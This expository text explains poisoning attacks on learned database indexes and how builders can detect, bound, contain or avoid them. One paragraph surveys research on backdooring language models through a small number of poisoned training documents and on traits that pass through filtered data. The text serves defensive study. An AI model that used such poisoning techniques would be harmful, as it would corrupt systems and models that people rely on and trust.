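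An attacker can avoid this check more effectively by poisoning only one part of a large index. Suppose an RMI divides 200 million keys equally among 10,000 lines, and the attacker poisons one line at a rate of 10%. The 2,000 added keys are only 0.001% of the full set, so the builder would need about 74 billion trusted keys to notice them in the overall CDF. Checking each line separately would take about 3,100 trusted keys per line, or 31 million in total. The per-line figure is based on a stricter threshold, because 10,000 checks at the 5% level could produce up to 500 false alarms.

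The trusted sample also has to represent the legitimate keys the builder expects now. If it predates the branch, keys from the branch's customers will look poisoned. A sample of easily verified keys, such as those of long-standing customers, can cause the same problem.

Comparing CDFs shows where new keys fall in the order of the trusted ones, which a plot of the key values does not. In Jue's tests on Facebook data, the inserted keys looked widely spread by value but fell into a narrow band of the clean keys' ranks. The plot of values alone couldn't show why attacks did less damage on that data set than on the others.

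An alarm shows that the full set differs from the trusted sample, but it doesn't identify the poisoned keys. The largest jump can point to a suspicious region, and if that region is a solid block of keys in otherwise sparse data, nearly every key in it is probably poisoned. But if the attacker spreads 100 keys over a region that already has 100 legitimate ones, deleting the region removes one legitimate key for every poisoned one. Deleting half of its keys at random would leave about 50 poisoned keys and lose about 50 legitimate ones.

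### Who sent a key, when, and with what else

To choose between keys in the same region, the builder needs information that isn't in their values. Provenance records, which show where each key came from, can supply it. If 11 and 13 came from customers whose identities the builder has checked, and 12 came from an account created an hour earlier, the builder has more reason to suspect 12.

Grouping keys by source also makes statistical checks more powerful. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider data that arrive in batches of at least k points, one batch per source. A share ε of the sources is malicious and may send anything. Each honest source draws its points from a distribution within total variation distance η of a common one. They prove that a builder can recover the common distribution with an error of order

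η + ε/√k,

and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited sources. With 10% malicious sources and 100 keys from each source, the ε term falls from the order of 10% to the order of 1%.

Grouping keys by source helps because whole batches can be compared. In an honest batch of k keys, the share that falls in any given region varies by chance by about 1/√k, so a malicious source that sends all its keys to one region stands out. To avoid detection, it can shift that share by only about 1/√k. If a fraction ε of sources do this, they shift the region's share of all keys by about ε/√k. Grouping gives no advantage if every source sends a single key.

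η matters for keys because honest sources often differ from one another. If a branch submits only its own consecutive customer numbers, its keys have almost nothing in common with those of other branches. People who add coffee shops to a map mostly add ones near where they live. In such cases η can be close to 1, and the guarantee is useless unless the builder compares each source with others of the same kind.

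The method may also need an unrealistic number of sources. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) explains that, without assumptions about the distribution's shape, reaching this accuracy takes on the order of *n*/ε² batches, where *n* is the number of possible values. For keys among 100,000 numbers and 10% malicious sources (ε = 0.1), that is around 10 million batches. Counting keys in 100 intervals instead of at every number would reduce the requirement to around 10,000 batches, but the builder would not learn where keys lie within each interval.

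Timing can also help. An attacker who sends 100 neighbouring keys in one night leaves a different record from a branch that gains 100 customers over three months. But a data migration also delivers many keys from one source in one night, so the builder has to compare the record with what the business did. An attacker can imitate ordinary timing by sending keys slowly, and can open many accounts or steal existing ones. Provenance is most useful when accounts are hard to create and the attacker can't alter the records.

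Recent work on language models also shows the limits of inspecting data for harmful content. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a "student" model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred them. The later version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that this happened even after filtering. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to one method of fine-tuning. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that tracing a trait to training examples and filtering them out doesn't reliably remove it, but in October *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reported a method that blocks the transfer without harming the model's performance on its task. A low poisoning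 rate isn't much reassurance either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that 250 documents were enough, just 0.00016% of the largest training run, but they only taught the model to produce gibberish. *SilentCall* (2026) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning an AI agent, where no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests that, for data written by a model, tracking where the data came from and testing the source model may still work where filtering the content fails.

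## Limiting the damage from keys that pass the checks

A builder who can't identify every poisoned key can still limit the harm from the ones they miss. One way is to limit the number of new keys, using the upper bound that Sato and colleagues calculate for the MSE of a single line, which holds however badly the filters work.

### Calculating the worst case

Finding the worst attack exactly takes far too long on a large set. Sato and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that gives the attacker two advantages, so its answer can't be lower than the true worst case.

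One advantage is that the attacker may add copies of keys already in the set. A poisoned key can then be moved until it equals a legitimate one, and the most damaging attack consists entirely of such copies.

The other is that the builder has to move early. In reality, the attacker chooses the keys and the builder then fits the best line to them. In the easier problem, the builder commits to a slope, the attacker responds to it, and the builder then chooses only the intercept. This can only help the attacker:

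max over attacks (min over slopes of the MSE) ≤ min over slopes (max over attacks of the MSE).

For a fixed slope w and the best intercept, the MSE is

Var(rank) − 2w × Cov(key, rank) + w² × Var(key).

When an attacker adds λ keys to n legitimate ones, the worst attack on a fixed slope depends on how far the line rises between the smallest and largest keys. If it rises by less than n + λ ranks, the attacker makes all the added keys copies of a single key. Otherwise, the attacker places them at the two ends of the range. The builder therefore needs to compare only about n + λ attacks. Each attack gives a U-shaped curve when plotted against the slope w. To find the bound, the builder takes the highest curve's value at each w and then the smallest of those values.

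For one key added to the seven in the example, the best slope to commit to is 0.1696. The attacker's options are then:

| Key the attacker copies | MSE at slope 0.1696 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 |
| 11 | 0.306 |
| 13 | 0.3107 |
| 19 | 0.222 |
| 32 | 0.256 |
| 36 | 0.3110 |
| 39 | 0.291 |

The bound is 0.311, which is 4% above the 0.298 that the attacker can achieve by adding 12 keys. In the 3,000 small cases that Sato and colleagues could solve exactly, the bound was never more than 9.2% too high. Most of the excess on sparse keys comes from making the builder move early, while on dense keys it comes from allowing copies. The bound predicts damage even when legitimate keys fill the whole range and leave no room for new ones.

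Two of the three search methods that Sato and colleagues tried for this calculation never took more than 0.003 seconds per line, so either could check 100,000 lines of similar size in at most five minutes.

### Turning the bound into a limit on new keys

A builder can calculate the bound for one new key, then two, and so on, and stop accepting keys when the bound exceeds the highest tolerable MSE. For the seven keys, it grows as follows:

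| New keys accepted | Upper bound on the MSE | Compared with 0.128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.311 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 0.660 | 5.1 times |
| 3 | 1.175 | 9.2 times |
| 4 | 1.857 | 14.5 times |

A builder who can tolerate a tenfold increase can accept three keys without vetting them.

To choose a tolerance, the builder needs to know what a higher MSE costs in lookup time. If the MSE is M, the average error is at most √M positions, and an exponential search doubles its step on average at most about

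log₂(1 + √M)

times. In the earlier set with a solid block of 100 poisoned keys, M is 830, so the limit is 4.9 doublings. The actual average was 4.3. Because the cost grows so slowly, a builder who cares only about lookup time can often tolerate far more than a tenfold rise in MSE.

The guarantee covers only keys between the smallest and largest existing ones, so the builder still needs a range check. In the earlier example, an extra key of 1,000 raised the MSE to 3.31, more than ten times the bound for one key. The guarantee also requires the builder to measure every increase from the same vetted set. If the builder instead allows a tenfold rise each month, measured from the current MSE, an attacker could in principle raise the MSE a hundredfold in two months.

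The limit applies to legitimate keys too. In some of the experiments, 4% poison raised the MSE up to tenfold, so keeping the MSE of such a line from rising more than tenfold means allowing at most about 40 new keys per 1,000. A growing database could soon reach that limit without any attack.

Sato and colleagues' analysis applies to each small line in an RMI separately. They say it doesn't apply directly to the whole RMI, because an RMI is hierarchical and nonlinear. Setting one limit for the entire index gives a builder no useful guarantee, because an attacker could use all of it on a single line.

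A PGM-index needs an upper bound on the number of lines instead. In their later work, Sato and colleagues calculate one by dividing the keys into blocks, fixing a slope for each block and working out how many added keys it takes to force extra lines. They then assign the permitted keys to the blocks where they would add the most lines. On the YCSB data, 1% poison could raise the number of lines from 663 to at most 17,600, and their attack reached 10,300. Across all their tests, the bound was at most 1.92 times the number of lines the attack produced.

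### Guarantees for individual predictions

In ordinary regression, a builder can also limit how far poison moves each prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) developed such methods, which they call certified regression. The simplest form splits the training points into separate groups, fits one model to each group and takes the median of the models' predictions. A fixed rule assigns each point to a group based on the point alone, so an added point affects only one model.

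Suppose nine models predict 480, 488, 493, 497, 500, 504, 507, 512 and 520, so the median is 500. Two poisoned points can spoil at most two of the models, so whatever those two predict, the median stays between 493 and 507. The builder doesn't have to know which points are poisoned or assume anything about how the attacker chose them.

The same calculation would work for models of key positions if each group ranked only its own keys. But it limits only the change in the prediction, while poisoned keys also move the records. If an attacker adds 100 keys below a record, the record moves up 100 places, but the median may hardly change. Each lookup would also have to run several models. For an index, the bound on the MSE is more useful because it accounts for the shifted ranks.

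### What the experiments measured

Published damage figures range from 3% to more than a thousandfold. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023) reported the largest in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*. They attacked ALEX by inserting keys while the index was in use, and measured throughput, the number of requests it handles per second.

| Study | Index and attack | Measure | Largest damage |
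|---|---|---|---|
| Kornaropoulos and colleagues | RMI, synthetic keys | MSE | 300 times higher |
| Kornaropoulos and colleagues | RMI, real salaries | MSE | 4 to 24 times higher |
| Sato and colleagues | one line, 20% poison | lookup time | 1.6 times longer |
| Bachfischer and colleagues | PGM-index, up to 20% poison | lookup time | 1.3 times longer |
| Jue | ALEX, poisoned before building | lookup time | 1.03 times longer |
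| Jue | ALEX, repeated insertions | lookup time | 2.8 times longer |
| Yang and colleagues | ALEX, repeated insertions | throughput | 12 times lower, or out of memory |
| Yang and colleagues | ALEX with a modified splitting rule | throughput | 1,641 times lower |
| Sato and colleagues | PGM-index, 10% poison | size | 120 times larger |
| Sato and colleagues | PGM-index, 10% poison | lookup time | 1.22 times longer |
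| Sato and colleagues | ALEX, 10% poison before building | size | 129 times larger |

Bachfischer and colleagues report a deterioration of up to 20% in their abstract, but a factor of up to 1.3 for the PGM-index in their results section. ALEX showed no significant slowdown on their small synthetic dataset.

The factor of 1,641 comes from a patched version of ALEX, not the one its developers released. Yang and colleagues had found a way to make ALEX run out of memory and considered a patch that would prevent this. When they attacked the patched version, its throughput collapsed. The released version became 2.1 to 8.8 times slower when half the requests were insertions, and up to 12 times slower when a tenth were. On two of the four data sets, it ran out of memory before they could measure its speed.

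### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing model error with lookup time. An MSE 300 times higher means a typical error about 17 times larger, which adds about four steps to a binary search. Every lookup also spends time evaluating the model and fetching data from memory, which poisoning may not affect much.

Sato and colleagues ran the RMI attack of Kornaropoulos and colleagues on RMIs with hundreds of millions of keys, and it slowed lookups by at most 4%. Their own attack, designed for the PGM-index, slowed the same RMIs by up to 40%. They suggest that an attack on the squared error can use up its keys creating a few very large errors, which barely affect the average search. The RMI attack also assumes that every line covers the same number of keys, which may not be true of the index it targets.

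Poisoning also affects each design differently. An RMI has a fixed size, 0.19 megabytes in these tests, so its predictions get worse. A PGM-index keeps its errors within a set limit and grows instead. ALEX leaves gaps between records and adapts its structure to the keys, so keys that are hard to fit lead to more nodes. This is how Jue could find almost no slowdown in ALEX while Sato and colleagues made it 129 times larger on uniform keys. The two studies used different attacks as well as different measures.

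Some of the multiples are large because the index built on clean data was tiny. On YCSB, the PGM-index grew 120-fold, from about 0.01 megabytes to 1.2. On the other five real data sets, the same attack made it 1.5 to 6.7 times larger.

Attacks on a working index exploit the procedures it uses to make room for new keys, which poisoning before construction doesn't exploit. The memory attack by Yang and colleagues needs only copies of one key. When a group of keys becomes too slow to search, ALEX splits the node that holds them by cutting its range of values in half. Identical keys all land in the same half, so the new node is as slow as the old one and ALEX splits it again. Each split can double a table of pointers. After 423 to 692 insertions into an index of 10 million keys, the repeated splits used up all the memory on machines with 64 to 384 gigabytes.

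The attack works only if the database accepts duplicate keys. Yang and colleagues object that banning duplicates would make ALEX less versatile. Limiting the number of copies of each key would be less restrictive, though nobody appears to have tested this. Any such change would be worth testing against new attacks, because the patch introduced a new weakness. It made ALEX enlarge a slow node instead of splitting it, which let an attacker force ALEX to copy and refit its largest nodes repeatedly.

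### Ordinary data can do similar damage

Learned indexes can also slow down without an attacker. In *Understanding Robustness Issues of Updatable Learned Indexes*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran 124 test cases on one synthetic and three real data sets, each with 200 million keys. They varied how many keys they loaded at the start, whether these came from the whole range or only the lowest part, and whether the rest arrived in sorted or random order. In practice, keys often arrive in sorted order because new customer numbers and timestamps usually increase.

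Single-threaded lookup throughput varied across the cases by 84.4% for ALEX, 120.4% for LIPP (another learned index), and 9.7% for a B+-tree (the common form of B-tree). In the worst cases, ALEX and LIPP took up ten times as much space as the data. Two other learned indexes crashed or ran out of time in many of the 124 tests, one of them in 87.

Earlier benchmarks mostly loaded a random half of the data and then inserted the rest in random order. That suits learned indexes, because the new keys follow the same distribution as the old ones. A builder should therefore be wary of a vendor's speed figures from such a test, even if nobody is likely to attack the index. A limit on new keys also protects against legitimate keys that are hard to fit.

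### Keeping suspect keys in a separate tree

The separate table for flagged records could be an ordinary B-tree. A false positive then slows lookups slightly but loses no records. Sato and colleagues suggest separating suspicious keys this way but haven't tested it.

Their measurements give a rough idea of the added lookup time. On the Amazon data, a lookup took about 0.8 microseconds in the clean PGM-index and 0.95 in a B+-tree. If 5% of lookups had to search both, the average would rise by about 0.05 microseconds, or 6%. Lookups for keys that don't exist would always search both.

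The separate tree keeps the main index accurate and fast but saves little or no memory. The B+-tree took up 15.6 megabytes for 220 million keys, so a tree for 20 million suspect keys would need about 1.4 megabytes. On the four real data sets of that size, letting 20 million poisoned keys into the PGM-index added 1.2 to 1.9 megabytes.

A builder could go further and keep every new key in the tree until someone has vetted its source. No unvetted key would then reach the learned model, and the builder wouldn't need a filter, but insertion would be slower. *Synchronized Rebuilds* (Namuganga and Bindschaedler, 2026) compared 13 indexes in more than 4,000 runs and found that learned indexes that hold new keys in buffers took two to three times as long as other designs. Adding a permanent buffer to a multithreaded version of ALEX made a run with 16 threads take about 17 times as long. A separate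 tree therefore suits data that users mostly read.

The limit on new keys works well with the separate tree, which takes any further unvetted keys once a line has accepted as many as the limit allows. A cap on each source's insertions stops any one source from using up the whole allowance and pushing honest users' keys into the slower tree. The overall limit is still needed because an attacker may control many accounts.

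Another idea is to insert decoy keys in advance where an attacker would put poisoned ones. Sato and colleagues reject this for the PGM-index because the decoys would do the same damage as an attack, even if none ever came. On YCSB, decoys matching the 10% attack would make the index 120 times larger.

### Monitoring and rebuilding

A builder can also respond to damage once it shows. In an RMI, the natural sign is the error of each line after refitting. The original design by Kraska and colleagues replaces any small model whose error exceeds a threshold with a B-tree. An attacker who spoils a line can then degrade performance on that block of keys by at most the difference between a good learned index and a B-tree.

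For ALEX, the signal is how often nodes split or expand. In Jue's experiments, lookup times rose in jumps as the index reorganised itself. But normal growth also causes sudden waves of reorganisation, and Namuganga and Bindschaedler explain when. ALEX initially fills each node to 70% of its capacity and rebuilds it at 80%, which lowers the level to 60%. If new keys are distributed like the old ones, most nodes reach 80% at about the same time, after growing by a seventh. An index that starts with 100 million keys would then go through waves of rebuilding at about 114, 152 and 203 million. Rebuilds far from these points are worth investigating, though keys arriving in sorted order could also cause them.

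These waves can be hard to see in the usual speed statistics. Database operators often track the 99.9th percentile, the time that only one operation in a thousand exceeds. This figure was only 1.8 times as high in batches that contained a wave as in other batches, but the number of insertions that took more than 100 microseconds was 828 times as high. Changes in the size of the index also reveal the waves, without any timing. In one run, 16 of the 23 changes in size between batches were below 0.05 gigabytes and six were above 0.5.

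A builder should monitor speed and also check that every inserted key is still there, since a lost record is worse than a slow lookup. Under stress, three of the five learned indexes that Namuganga and Bindschaedler ran with several threads lost keys or stopped making progress, although two of them were running with a substitute for a proprietary mathematical routine. Standard benchmarks don't check for missing keys afterwards.

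Rebuilding the whole index from its current keys can undo damage caused by the order and timing of insertions. Sato and colleagues built ALEX from scratch on data that included keys from two attacks on a working ALEX. ALEX's structure could then be fitted to all the keys, and these attacks did less harm than one designed for the PGM-index. But a rebuild keeps every poisoned key, and the PGM-index attack still made the new ALEX about 99 times larger on YCSB. A rebuild also takes time, so an attacker who can force repeated rebuilds can slow the database that way too.

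### Choosing an ordinary B-tree

A builder can avoid most of these problems by not using a learned index. In tests by Sato and colleagues, adding 10% poisoned keys made the B+-tree about 10% larger, as the same number of legitimate keys would, and changed lookup times by about 1%. The next table compares the B+-tree with the PGM-index on the six real data sets, with sizes in megabytes and lookup times in microseconds.

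| Data set | PGM-index size, clean → poisoned | B+-tree size, poisoned | PGM-index lookup, clean → poisoned | B+-tree lookup, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amzn | 4.2 → 10.5 | 62.3 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Osmc | 10.4 → 15.7 | 62.3 | 0.92 → 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Face | 4.0 → 5.9 | 15.6 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.80 |
| YCSB | 0.01 → 1.2 | 15.6 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Longitudes | 0.21 → 1.4 | 15.6 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.80 |
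| Longlat | 0.93 → 2.2 | 15.6 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.80 |

The attack removes most of the PGM-index's speed advantage over the B+-tree. Afterwards the PGM-index is faster on only two data sets, and by no more than 0.02 microseconds. But it is still 2.6 to 13 times smaller, and it would remain smaller even if an attack reached the upper bound on the number of lines. At about 16 bytes per line, the poisoned PGM-index would then take up roughly 31 megabytes on Osmc and 11 on Face, compared with 62.3 and 15.6 for the B+-tree.

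The PGM-index is therefore still the better choice under this attack if memory is scarce. The B+-tree is safer for a builder who mainly wants fast lookups and accepts keys from strangers. On the four data sets with 200 million legitimate keys, it uses only about 10 to 14 megabytes more than the poisoned PGM-index.
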